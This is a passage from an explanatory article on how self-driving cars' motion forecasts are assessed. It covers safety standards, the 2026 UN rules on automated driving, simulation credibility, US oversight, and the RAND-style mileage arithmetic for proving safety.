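The car could also have compared its forecast with the visible part of the bus. Suppose the software predicts that the bus will keep a constant speed, but the bus is slowing by 2 m/s every second. Its rear will be 25 cm behind the forecast position after half a second and 1 m behind after a second. A growing error like this is a good reason to start braking before finding the cause.

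The Phoenix case is harder to anticipate. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have flagged a pickup travelling backwards at an angle, and the car could then have stayed further back. An error band with 90% coverage over ordinary traffic would have helped little, because such a rare case barely affects overall coverage. A reachable set would have included the pickup's actual path only if the engineer had allowed for turned wheels.

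### Hazards without a malfunction

The standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a short circuit or a program that doesn't do what its specification requires. A newer international standard, ISO 21448 from 2022, covers hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is a clear example, since the NTSB notes that the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

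The standard calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency*, and the circumstances that turn it into dangerous behaviour a *triggering condition*. In Tempe, the insufficiency was that the software discarded earlier positions, and the triggering condition was a person whose appearance made the label keep changing. The three conditions in Cruise's recall report also describe a triggering condition well.

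ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or non-hazardous. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. For a motion forecast, this means looking for conditions that make the forecast wrong and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no maximum forecast error, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify its own acceptance criteria.

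UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what belongs in a *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. It must cover prediction as a separate function, alongside perception and planning. The standard doesn't prescribe a single test method or a pass mark.

Under UL 4600, manufacturers should also monitor whether the claims in the safety case remain true after release. For example, a manufacturer might claim that a change of label doesn't make a forecast worse. It could then measure the forecast error in the two seconds after each change, and investigate if that error rises. This would be a useful test of a forecast, but UL 4600 doesn't require it, so the manufacturer has to think of it.

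### The UN rules and simulated evidence

In June 2026, countries at the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. Under the older one, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the other agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The European Commission (2022) had already issued EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

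According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists manufacturers' main obligations, which are to have a system for managing safety, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release.

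A co-chair of the drafting group explained, in the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on these obligations than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. His summary mentions no separate accuracy test for motion forecasts. The rules require good forecasts indirectly, because a car can't drive as well as a careful human if it keeps misjudging what others will do. A careful driver who sees the back of a bus slowing down will slow down too, whatever the front seems to be doing.

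Simulation can produce a huge number of tests, so the rules require manufacturers to show that it is credible enough for its purpose. Earlier UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles divide credibility into five properties:

- *Capability*: what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
- *Accuracy*: how closely its results match real measurements.
- *Correctness*: whether its data and calculations are sound.
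- *Usability*: whether the people using it have the right training and procedures.
- *Fitness for purpose*: whether it suits the vehicle's intended conditions of use.

A simulator could calculate every vehicle's motion perfectly and still miss the Tempe fault if it supplied the correct label for each object. The simulation has to include a classifier that changes an object's label over time to find that fault. It also has to hide the front of the bus from the simulated sensors to find the Cruise fault, and allow towed vehicles with turned wheels to find the Phoenix fault. A simulator may therefore be credible for testing brakes but not for testing forecasts.

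GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to explain one paragraph of the draft rules. Under the proposal, simulated confirmatory tests are expected to stay within the scope and capability of the tools. For motion forecasts, this should mean comparing simulated and recorded movements for each kind of situation in which the manufacturer relies on the results.

Some details are still open. A draft guidance document on interpreting the rules was due to go to the responsible UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A UN workshop has also discussed whether simulation could replace physical tests in vehicle regulations generally. GlobalAutoRegs lists levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved questions. The same page gives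 June 2027 as the planned date for a reference document on AI. GlobalAutoRegs also records that China has submitted papers on driving prediction and its uncertainty to the UN's work on AI in vehicles, so later documents may deal with forecasts more directly.

### What the United States requires

The United States has no equivalent approval process in which a federal agency examines a car's forecasts before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. In 2019, NTSB noted that these standards contained no requirements for automated driving systems. Developers could voluntarily submit a safety self-assessment, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) didn't approve or reject. NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory for companies that test on public roads.

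The US vote for the UN rules doesn't by itself change American law. Before the vote, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including on how the US position could relate to future domestic action. According to its *Notice and Request for Comment*, the agency has also studied how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. These projects concern vehicle rules in general and don't create a test for motion forecasts. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that federal agencies continued to pursue regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of the year.

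Federal oversight therefore depends heavily on what happens after release. Companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and NHTSA (2026) has asked to renew this requirement in a shorter form. If a company or the agency finds a safety defect, the company must recall the affected equipment. The public learned of the Cruise and Waymo forecasts through such recalls. States control whether and how vehicles may operate on their roads, so a company may also need a state permit.

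### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show by counting crashes that they were safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

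Estimating the death rate accurately takes far longer. The relative margin of error for a count of N independent events is about 1.96/√N, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means

$$\frac{96}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 8.8 \text{ billion miles}$$

The same hundred cars would need about 400 years. Larger fleets shorten the time but not the distance.

Waymo reported more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared the company's record over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same areas and found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries. At the human rate RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 44 injuries over that distance, so a large reduction is easy to detect. They would be expected to have only 0.6 deaths,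 so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence about the fleet's fatal crash rate.

Good results over many miles don't show that every part of the software is sound. One update introduced the Cruise fault, so miles driven before 12 January 2023 could not have revealed it. Earlier miles can support a new version only if the company shows, with an argument and tests, that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

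Repeating familiar routes also adds less evidence of safety than the same mileage on varied routes. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If no one had pushed a bicycle across the road at night during any of those trips, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such encounters below about one trip in 17,000, but the trips would not have tested how the car responds to one.

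Road miles are much more informative if the company uses them to check forecasts as well as to count crashes. A car that forecasts the movement of ten objects ten times a second makes 14,400 forecasts in a mile at 25 mph. Successive forecasts are far from independent, but the car can compare most of them with what happened a few seconds later, even if nobody came close to a collision. A person who walks across an empty road when the software predicted she would stand still leaves a record of the error. Uber's engineers could have found the Tempe fault in records like that if they had sorted the errors by whether the object's label had just changed.
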